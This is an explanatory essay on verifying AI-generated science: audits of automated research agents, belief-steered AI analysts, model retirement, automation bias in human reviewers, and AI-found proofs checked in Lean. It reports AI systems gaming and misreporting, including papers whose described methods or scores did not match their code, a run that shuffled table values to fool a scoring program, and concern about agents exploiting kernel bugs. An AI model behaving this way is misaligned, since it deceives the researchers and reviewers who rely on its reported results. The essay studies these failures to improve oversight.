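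The problem of invented references seems solved, at least for systems that look up their references. ScientistOne and The AI Scientist both take their citations from a database, and neither invented any. DeepScientist relied on the model's memory and invented 21 percent of its references.

The other faults are harder to prevent. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1 because the system had presented an internal quantity as the benchmark score. Another described an algorithm called STAR with several components, none of which were in the code. In four of The AI Scientist's papers, the reported score and the submitted code came from different experiments. One of these papers reported a score of 25.39 for a program that scored 22.79.

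AutoResearchClaw did badly even though it has safeguards. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a registry of every number the experiments produce, and the system rejects a draft if its results section contains a number that isn't in the registry. That check can't catch a real number with the wrong label. Five of the system's 15 programs also crashed in the audit because they needed files missing from the submission.

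Google designed and ran the audit, and its own system, ScientistOne, ranked first. Its researchers had to adapt the other systems to the five problems, and they advise readers to ignore The AI Scientist's results on rules and methods because that system was built for a different kind of task. ScientistOne's record is also worse than the table shows. In one run, its code shuffled values between the columns of a table, a trick the scoring program did not detect. Only one of the audit's five AI judges flagged the run, so it was counted as clean.

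The one ScientistOne paper that didn't match its code described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a simple routing procedure that never called a language model. In their announcement, Meng and Pfister give the same phrase as an example of what the competing systems wrote. Perhaps one of those systems wrote it too, but readers would have to check the papers to find out.

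### A sound chain and a bad study

The drug study could pass all four checks even though the blood tests produced its finding. The 30 percent would match the log, the code would do what the methods section describes, and all forty references would exist. A real reference may also say something different from what the manuscript claims. Meng and colleagues concede that their audit checks only whether a reference exists, and that it does not cover scientific correctness or novelty.

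In ScientistOne's own evaluation, an automated reviewer accepted only 6 of the system's 15 papers, although every score the reviewer could check was right. Across all five systems, the reviewer's most frequent complaints were that the papers did not compare their methods with published ones and did not test them in a complete working system. Those are faults in study design, which linking claims to log lines will not reveal.

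The five problems were also unusually easy to audit because each came with a program that scores any solution. Epidemiology has no such program, so an auditor could confirm that the agent's code gives 30 percent but could not check that figure against the drug's true effect.

### The same data, different conclusions

An evidence chain also traces a finding to only one of the many analyses an agent could have run. Human researchers have the same problem. When 29 teams analysed the same football records, 20 found that referees gave significantly more red cards to dark-skinned players, and 9 did not. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) specified the quantity to estimate and collected almost 5,000 analyses by AI analysts of those records and two other datasets. An AI auditor judged a third of the analyses invalid. The rest still disagreed, and on one dataset they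 disagreed about the direction of the effect.

Agents can disagree even when nobody pushes them towards an answer. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents ten years of trading data for a large US stock-market fund and asked, among other things, how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found it grew by 6.1 percent a year, while those that counted shares found it fell by 4.6 percent. Both answers can be right, because the same share counts for more dollars when its price rises. But a paper that reports one will mislead a reader who has the other in mind.

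Gao and Xiao tried to bring the agents' results closer together. Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread. Showing each agent the five top-rated reports had a large effect, but mostly because the agents imitated them. For trading volume, 87 percent of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, and 68 percent of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

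Agreement between agents can also be misleading. All 150 agents estimated the trend with the same basic method, and none used an approach that 58 percent of human teams had chosen for similar questions. The wording of the instructions may explain part of this. Still, a lead researcher who runs the same agent ten times and gets the same result has learned little about whether another reasonable analysis would give that result.

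A hint about the expected answer can also influence the result. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents a short paragraph stating a belief, then told them to analyse the data rigorously. Agents given opposite beliefs about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state tended to reach opposite conclusions. The gap between their results was 72 percent as large as the gap between human researchers who held those views. A smaller gap remained when the team scrambled the data to remove any real link.

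According to the logs, each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. The two camps' results were nearly identical at first, then diverged. When early models linked immigration to slightly lower support for welfare, an anti-immigration agent treated this as a finding, while a pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Both responses are defensible. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86 percent of the reports. Human experts checked a sample of 40, and most of the experts passed 78 percent of those.

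Bertran and colleagues found a weaker effect. Telling their agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, and the big shifts came from urging them to look for support. Miao and colleagues' agents had 100 results to choose from, which may have given a mild belief more influence. Either way, the drug team should worry about its two-sentence instruction, because any mention that the team suspected kidney damage would have given the agent a belief to work from.

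Analyses that take little effort to run also make it possible to measure the problem. Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value", the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents run many analyses and record every one. A low m-value suggests that the reported analysis is unusual.

Gao and Xiao tried a similar idea on ten published studies. Their agents listed the choices open to the original researchers, and a separate agent removed those it judged invalid. The system then ran a large set of the valid combinations, at a typical cost of $56 per study. It reproduced the main result of all ten studies, but in two of them, none of the alternative analyses supported the published conclusion at the usual level of statistical significance. Researchers may disagree with the agent about which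 alternatives were valid, so this doesn't refute those studies. It does show that a successful reproduction can be weak evidence that a conclusion is robust.

### Models that nobody can run again

The drug team can reproduce its 30 percent without the agent, because the agent left behind ordinary code. If a language model had instead read the doctors' notes and decided which patients had kidney disease, anyone reproducing the study would need the same model. They would also need it to check whether the agent would drop the same patients again.

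Researchers trying to reproduce a finding often can't get the model that produced it. The most capable models are usually closed, so people can use them only through the company that runs them. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language technology. Of those that used closed models from the three main American providers, 71.6 percent relied on at least one version that its provider had since marked for retirement, and 34.3 percent on one that had already been shut down. Only 14 percent of mentions of models gave the exact version. Dong and colleagues also cite an attempt to reproduce 85 studies that relied on OpenAI's models. None could be fully reproduced, partly because some models had been retired.

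Medicine has the same problem. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found that 42 percent of model mentions in biomedical papers were of models that had been retired before publication or would be within two years. A third of the papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Anthropic had withdrawn it. Luo and colleagues had to replace the same model in The AI Scientist during their own experiments because it had been withdrawn.

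A model can also change while keeping its name. Wolfrath and colleagues warn that companies can update a model without telling anyone, so a researcher who gets a different answer may not know whether the original result was fragile or the model has changed. Open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, avoid this problem. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that a user with enough computing power can run a known version of such a model. Even then, the output can vary from run to run, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

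When a model is no longer available, the best substitute is a record of its outputs. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models in its own study were no longer available when the researchers checked again. The researchers had kept 293 raw outputs, so others can still check much of the analysis, but nobody can put the same questions to those ten models again.

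## How well do people catch errors when they check AI's work?

Code, logs and saved outputs help only if someone reads them and notices the errors. With most research agents, a person does this at the end of the run, an arrangement Emami and colleagues call inadequate. Experiments on people checking a machine's work mostly support that view, but the largest experiment on research papers suggests that people miss most errors even without AI.

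### When the machine answers first

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one's own judgment or other evidence would correct it. Researchers first described it in aviation. It happens partly because people see the suggestion before they form their own view. A radiologist who looks at a scan with no suggestion has to judge it herself. If the word "suspicious" is already on the screen, she starts from there and may stop looking once the image seems to fit, which psychologists call anchoring. The lead researcher in the drug study is in the same position, because she reads "30 percent" before seeing any patient records.

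Language models may make the problem worse because they write fluently and sound confident whether or not they are right. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

The same review describes the clearest measurement of automation bias, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

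Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3 to 24.8 percent for moderately experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent for very experienced ones, so even the experts were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions didn't come from a real AI product, which might make fewer mistakes. The radiologists might also have scored below 80 percent without any suggestion.

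In a 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Without AI, inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, the same as very experienced readers. When shown the false findings, the inexperienced readers did so in only 7 of 30, while the very experienced readers stayed at 19. The inexperienced readers could apparently judge the scans about as well as the experts, but they gave up correct judgments when the AI's findings differed. Nine readers are too few to show that experts are immune to this bias, and the experts in the mammogram experiment were not immune.

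Warning people that an AI system is unreliable may not stop them from accepting its errors. According to the review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after such a warning.

### Looking for errors in published papers

Checking a study takes longer and is messier than rating a scan. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published social-science paper with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors, and propose and run two new robustness tests. The organisers knew of errors in some of the papers but had not made them public.

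Thirty-three teams worked without AI, 35 could use ChatGPT however they liked, and another 35 had ChatGPT lead the work. Members of the ChatGPT-led teams were not allowed to read the paper or look at the data and code, and had to pass everything through the chatbot.

| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
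| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams did. An error counted as major if it could, in theory, affect the paper's claims. The differences in minor errors could easily be due to chance.

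The experiment doesn't establish that automation bias caused the gap in major errors, though that is an obvious explanation. If relying on ChatGPT made people careless, the AI-assisted teams that used it least should have found the most errors. They found fewer, although that difference could be due to chance. Software may also have contributed to the gap. Human-only teams that worked in Stata, a statistics package, found significantly more major errors than every other group, and ChatGPT's built-in tool for running code used Python, not Stata. AI-assisted teams may also have spent time on the chatbot that other teams spent reading code.

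The most worrying result is that teams missed, on average, about 85 percent of the errors the organisers knew about. Based on the paper's estimates, AI-led teams missed roughly 93 percent, AI-assisted teams 82 percent and human-only teams 78 percent, so banning AI from the checking would not make human review reliable. The participants were researchers and graduate students who had most of a day to work and were explicitly told to look for errors. They had little incentive to find them, since everyone became a co-author regardless of performance, but many real reviewers have no more incentive.

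### Do newer models change the result?

The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o between February and November 2024, so the AI in this experiment is very old. Brodeur and colleagues call the AI-led result a lower bound on what a fully developed system could do.

Agents have since become good at reproducing results. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) concerns CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published findings. Agents now do this so well that the test can no longer distinguish the better ones. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports the same ability in the field Brodeur and colleagues studied. An AI-led team would probably do far better than 37 percent today.

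Finding errors is a different task from reproducing results, because rerunning faulty code gives the same faulty result. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes a system that writes code, runs it, and revises it until the output matches the published numbers. This catches mistakes that a single reading would miss. But if a mistake produced the published number, a system that stops when the numbers match may have reproduced that mistake.

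Some evidence suggests that AI agents can find problems too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that one agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. Someone still has to check whether each concern is an actual error.

It is less clear that people and current AI check work better together than separately. Emami and colleagues note that teams of people and AI rarely outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) argues more optimistically that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable. But it reports only 20 trials per condition and describes its evidence on how well people and AI complement each other as exploratory.

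### Which judgments researchers keep

Experiments with known errors measure how many of the errors people catch, but they provide little evidence about how scientists check AI in their own work. For *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) watched 15 researchers think aloud as they used AI tools. Eleven were doctoral students, most of them far enough along to have learned research before AI tools were common. Their fields ranged from astrophysics to the history of industrial labour.

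Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes and had five tasks. The researchers explored a paper with an AI tool of their choice, then used Research Rabbit, which maps how papers cite one another, to pick out lines of research and outline a literature review. They used Elicit, which summarises papers and answers questions about them, to follow one line further and brainstorm research questions. They then judged Elicit's summaries, and finally discussed how the tools might fit into their own projects.

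Nine of the 15 said that AI could not take responsibility for judging whether something was valuable, relevant or correct. A professor who studies misinformation would not use it to form research questions or hypotheses, or to find sources for her arguments. Ten restricted AI to what they considered low-stakes work, such as getting an overview of a field. But one researcher counted finding a gap in the literature as low-stakes, which comes close to choosing the research question.

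All 15 people judged credibility partly by outward signs, such as whether they knew the author, how many citations a paper had and where it was published. Eight also checked names, dates and citations by hand, sometimes more than once. These checks can expose an invented reference, but they are much less likely to catch a real one that doesn't support the claim. ChatGPT had given one neuroscience student citations that were probably real but unrelated to her topic.

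Seven participants in a study by Gautam and colleagues complained that the tools sounded equally confident whether or not a clear answer existed, which made it hard to tell which outputs needed the closest checking. The researchers planted no errors, so the study does not show how many errors participants would have caught. People may also check more carefully when someone is watching.

A much larger study of ordinary use, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), analysed over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. After about a third of requests, on average, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer. They did this more often when the request needed more scientific expertise, where mistakes are hardest for an outsider to spot. The study comes from OpenAI. It covers only what happened in the chat, so it misses cases where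 a scientist checked an answer against the original paper and found no problem.

### Too little time to check

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk.

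Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89 percent of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its outputs, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, those thresholds are 42 minutes and an hour and 45 minutes. The survey doesn't show how much AI output the scientists have to check in that time.

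The figures are self-reported, and Hall points out that recruiting through online panels may have brought in too many frequent AI users. A growing backlog isn't necessarily bad, since a laboratory may be glad to have more good ideas than it can test. But Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not measure the quality of the hypotheses. He suspects that many are plausible enough to deserve a test.

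The burden of checking also varies by field. Scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the largest share of their saved time on validation. A mathematician can check a proof at her desk, but a biologist has to make a predicted protein and test it to find out whether it works.

In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), three research teams worked with AI under time pressure, and all three reported that it produced material faster than they could evaluate it. The teams logged 33 interactions with the AI. They accepted one output, modified five, rejected none, and recorded no decision for the other 27. A missing entry may only mean that someone was too busy to fill in the log. Still, two of the three teams cut back on AI or switched it off at important moments, which suggests that they did have trouble keeping up.

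### How many claims does a person need to check?

Few people can check everything, so most check a sample. Suppose 5 percent of the claims in a large body of AI-written work are wrong and a researcher checks 20 at random. She has about a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of picking only correct claims and finding no errors.

If each check has a 5 percent chance of finding an error, a scientist needs 59 checks to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. At ten minutes each, that takes nearly ten hours, more than the average scientist says AI saves in a week.

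This calculation assumes that she recognises every error she lands on. The human-only teams in the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues found only about one in five of the known errors. If she does no better, each check has a 1 percent chance of exposing an error. She would then have an 82 percent chance of finding nothing in 20 checks, and would need 299 checks for the same 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. Checking a few claims carefully may therefore be more useful than checking many quickly.

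Even if she finds an error in a sample, she learns only that the work contains errors, and most of the others will still be in it. If she wants to protect one conclusion, she should start with the claims it depends on. In the drug study, those include the 30 percent figure and the decision to drop patients with fewer than two blood tests. Random checks are better for estimating how error-prone an agent is, because people otherwise tend to check what looks doubtful, and an agent's false claims can read just like its true ones.

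### Can AI do the checking?

AI doesn't get tired and can read every line of a log, so it could help when people don't have enough time to check. The safest automated checks don't depend on a language model's opinion. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) says that in theoretical computer science, automatic verification in formal languages such as Lean has made new results much easier to check. A program that reruns an analysis and compares the numbers also isn't affected by how persuasive the paper sounds. Neither kind of program can judge whether a study of heartburn drugs should have adjusted for visits to the doctor.

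For questions like that, the checker has to be a person or another language model. How much a second model helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose one AI checker misses 20 percent of errors. If a second also misses 20 percent, and its misses are unrelated to the first's, together they miss only 4 percent. If both miss the same errors, they still miss 20 percent, and their agreement gives the researcher false confidence.

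AI systems may share blind spots. When 150 AI agents analysed the same trading data, all of them used the same basic method to estimate the trend. In Google's audit of AI-written papers, four of five AI judges missed a trick that exploited the scoring program. These cases don't show how often this happens, and people have blind spots too. When agents slanted their analyses of immigration towards a belief they had been given, human experts approved nearly as large a share of the reports as an AI reviewer did.

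Google's audit went by majority vote, so the one judge that noticed the trick was outvoted. A rule that any single flag triggers a human check would have caught it, but would also produce more false alarms. The AI auditor that Luo and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 30 percent of sound projects even when it could see the logs. If five such auditors made their mistakes independently, 83 percent of sound projects would get at least one false flag, and people would have to check almost everything. The rule would be practical if auditors raised fewer false alarms, and newer models may well do so.

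An AI checker can also introduce its own automation bias, because a person who sees "No problems found" before examining the work may defer to that answer too.

A check is more likely to find something new when the checker has different information, training or motives from whoever did the work. In 2023, scientists at the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new inorganic compounds in under three weeks. The laboratory's own scientists and the journal's reviewers had accepted the claims. Two outside chemists, Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, who had no discovery of their own to protect, then reanalysed the work. They concluded that none of the compounds was truly new and that many of the supposed discoveries came from errors of analysis or interpretation. *Nature* later issued a formal correction, as Leonel da Silva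 and colleagues recount.

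## What happens when a proof is verified but nobody understands it?

Two chemists had to reanalyse the A-Lab's work to find out whether its compounds were new. In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a suitably written proof, so people can be certain that a theorem is true without knowing why. Until 2026, mathematicians mostly used one old example to discuss this problem.

### The four-colour theorem

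In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They used a computer to work through more cases than anyone could check by hand, and mathematicians argued about whether that counted as a proof.

The topologist William Thurston wrote in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem. People wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He compared them to beginners who print out the first 10,000 primes and then realise they didn't want a list of answers. He thought mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics.

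Opponents of unreadable AI proofs often quote this essay, which Thurston wrote to defend mathematics that lacked complete written proofs. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) recalls that he was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. Thurston had given other mathematicians a grand idea and some hints, but never published the full proof. Mathematicians now have the opposite problem, because AI can give them a complete proof without the insight. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn complained that Thurston had steered the discussion away from reliability and the written record. Computers can now supply more reliability than they could have hoped for, but Thurston's concern with human understanding remains.

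Mathematicians came to accept the four-colour proof. Heidari and Mohseni say this was partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand the program that checked the cases. The proof was not formally verified until 2005, according to MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*.

### What Lean checks

Formal verification uses a computer to check that a proof written in a precise formal language follows from its assumptions. Most mathematicians who do this use Lean. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says he chose it mainly for Mathlib, a large library of verified mathematics. He uses AI to formalise his own papers, so he understands the argument before Lean checks it.

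A short example on Lean's website shows how this works. The author defines a prime as a number larger than 1 that no smaller number above 1 divides, then states the theorem that every number larger than 1 has a prime factor, and then proves it. Either the number is prime, or some smaller number above 1 divides it, and the same argument gives that smaller number a prime factor. Lean turns this proof into elementary logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. If a step doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof.

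When the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and a few basic axioms, provided the kernel itself has no bugs. But the definitions may not mean what the author intended. Suppose an author wants to prove in Lean that every number larger than 1 has a prime factor. The author defines a prime as a number with no divisors strictly between 1 and itself, but forgets to require that it be larger than 1. Then 1 counts as a prime, and since 1 divides every number, a one-line proof can pick 1 as the factor. Lean would accept that proof, and the comment in the file would still describe the theorem the author intended.

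Some mistakes in a formal statement come to light because they make it false, so nobody can prove it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An author might write "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers", but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

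### What people still have to confirm

Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any Lean proof, especially one that AI wrote. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly the formal statement? And does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

The first can take the most human work. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently relies on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what that theorem means, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, because a wrong definition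 would often make the theorem false, but the example of the primes shows that a wrong definition can also make a theorem trivial.

Anthropic's AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He told the company he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, so his independent check depended on the company's hardware.

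De Moura (2026), who created Lean, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding flaws in Lean's kernel. He now ships Lean with four additional kernels, because the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. Under heavy supervision by the programmer Joachim Breitner, Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, and a proof that its checking method cannot accept a false theorem. Some people feared that an agent might exploit a kernel bug to avoid a difficult proof, but Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen one try unless somebody asked it to.

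### The Leiden Declaration

In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On June 2, a working group of sixteen mathematicians and other scholars published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). The declaration, which came from a workshop the previous autumn, lists five values of mathematical research and a threat to each.

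| Value | Threat from AI |
|---|---|
| Proofs give certainty and show why a result is true | Plausible but wrong arguments overload reviewers, and formal statements may mistranslate informal ones |
| Named authors take credit and responsibility | Models reuse people's work without citing it |
| Anyone can check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment | Researchers without access to the tools, or unwilling to use them, fall behind |
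| Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance | Companies announce results in press releases before the community can evaluate them |
| Mathematicians build up expert judgment and choose their own questions | Research moves towards questions that suit automation, and understanding may be lost |

The working group asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, find and credit the human work behind an AI result, and remain responsible for its correctness. It suggests that professional societies require human descriptions of the central arguments that AI produces, formal verification where appropriate, and that results continue to go through peer review. The group wants governments to regulate the AI industry and provide public computing facilities, and it asks companies that work with mathematicians to meet the standards mathematicians expect of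 one another.

The International Mathematical Union endorsed the Declaration, and at least 2,616 people have signed it. Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, praised it in a press release that Silicon Reckoner (2026) reprinted. He said that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding of mathematics, and that he generally avoids reading AI-generated text.

One criticism is that the Declaration adds little. In *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman describes it as essentially affirming long-established norms, and a reader of Silicon Reckoner commented that the three words "Show your work" would settle the matter. But mathematicians had less need to write these norms down when nearly everyone who produced major proofs had learned them as a student. A bigger weakness is that nobody can enforce the norms on companies, and the working group concedes that mathematicians have no recognised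 role in corporate decisions.

The text also became dated within six months, because it describes AI as a source of unreliable proofs, and by November the harder problem was a reliable proof that nobody could understand. Its warning about mistranslated formal statements remains more relevant.

### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", that is, reach infinite speed in finite time. On September 3, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated answer was becoming realistic and could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He pointed out that an answer would hardly change weather forecasting, because engineers and scientists already know from practice how well their fluid simulations work. On this view, most of the problem's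 value lies in what people learn by solving it.

Five days later, OpenAI published a solution. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can blow up under a smooth outside force.

Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted related results that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, obtained with significant help from AI. They proved blowup under a smooth force for several fluid equations, including the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. They held back a further result because Lean hadn't finished checking it, according to a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reprinted on bubbles.town.

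People understood their method from the start. Buckmaster explained the key ideas by phone to Tao (2026), who posted an outline the same day. The construction starts with a flow and adds small, rapidly varying corrections in one place. The slower parts of the flow amplify each correction exponentially until it dominates, and then the process repeats. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed this approach. Buckmaster and Alpöge had also spent weeks reworking the AI's arguments into an acceptable form. Thurston had observed that specialists can often explain the idea of a proof in a few minutes of conversation when the written version takes hours or days to read, but somebody has to understand the idea first.

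Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. The agents' logs might show how the agents arrived at the method, but not what OpenAI's staff had heard before setting them to work. The same day, according to *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026), Buckmaster called the events "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion. The comparison fits the loss of human supremacy, but unlike a chess game, which ends when someone wins, a proof still needs people to work out what it teaches.

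OpenAI also released a written proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes an October paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the written proof and the Lean proof do not correspond. The theorem is still proved, because the Lean proof does not depend on the written one. But a mathematician who reads the written proof to understand the result is studying an argument that Lean never checked.

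### Hundreds of results at once

On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Buzzard counts 722 papers, about 45 percent of which include some Lean code. Torres cites *Quanta Magazine*'s count of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt.

By mid-November, OpenAI had retracted three papers that had no Lean code because of a sign error. But Lean code offered less assurance than readers might expect. For around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Buzzard has no reason to think the remaining code would fail his tests, but for many of the papers, nobody had run those tests.

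So five weeks after the release, people had not finished working out which results were verified, let alone understood them. Enthusiasts responded by calling for the formalisation of all of mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support the goal but think rushing it would probably cause lasting damage.

### A refutation that people could simplify

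The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three of the variables. Trying every choice of values takes 2ⁿ attempts. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero, so the number of steps would grow exponentially with n even for the best method.

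On October 26, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation and said an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm ten days earlier with no human input. Anthropic's algorithm takes 2^(o(n)) steps, meaning the exponent grows more slowly than n. It may still be far too slow to settle whether P equals NP, the field's most famous question.

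Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's refutation came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Simplifying a proof usually requires working out which parts of it matter. The researchers may have had help from AI, so the simpler proofs aren't certain evidence that they understood the argument. But the simpler proofs give everyone else something shorter to read, and people seem to have absorbed this result faster than the autumn's other AI-led results.

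### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a known, regular set, have a real part of exactly one half. This would limit how far the number of primes below any given number can stray from a standard estimate. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the conjecture that he had found with Claude.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is probably more than people have ever written. There is no paper. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it would take more than 50 working years at 20 pages a day.

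Volunteers needed only a day to confirm that the proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through Buzzard's four questions:

- **Statement:** the formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the project that produced it the year before.
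- **Compilation:** dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output.
- **Match:** two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- **Kernel:** the official kernel, con-leche and several other checkers accepted the proof.

Claude helped find the proof and wrote one of the programs that checked it, but a false proof would also have had to get past several other checkers that outside programmers had written in different programming languages.

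By his own account, Alpöge steered the search, so he knows at least how the proof was found, and "nobody understands it" is slightly too strong. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier version of the problem and moved on to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude came up with a key idea near the end. Knowing how the proof was found is still much less than being able to explain why each part of it works.

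Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three results from the same day by how "digested" they were. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu's result came first because they had written a human-readable proof of blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force. Alpöge and Buckmaster's similar result for Navier–Stokes came second, with a readable but incomplete proof, and the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last. All three proofs relied heavily on AI, so the ranking reflects how much work people had put into the write-up more than who found the result.

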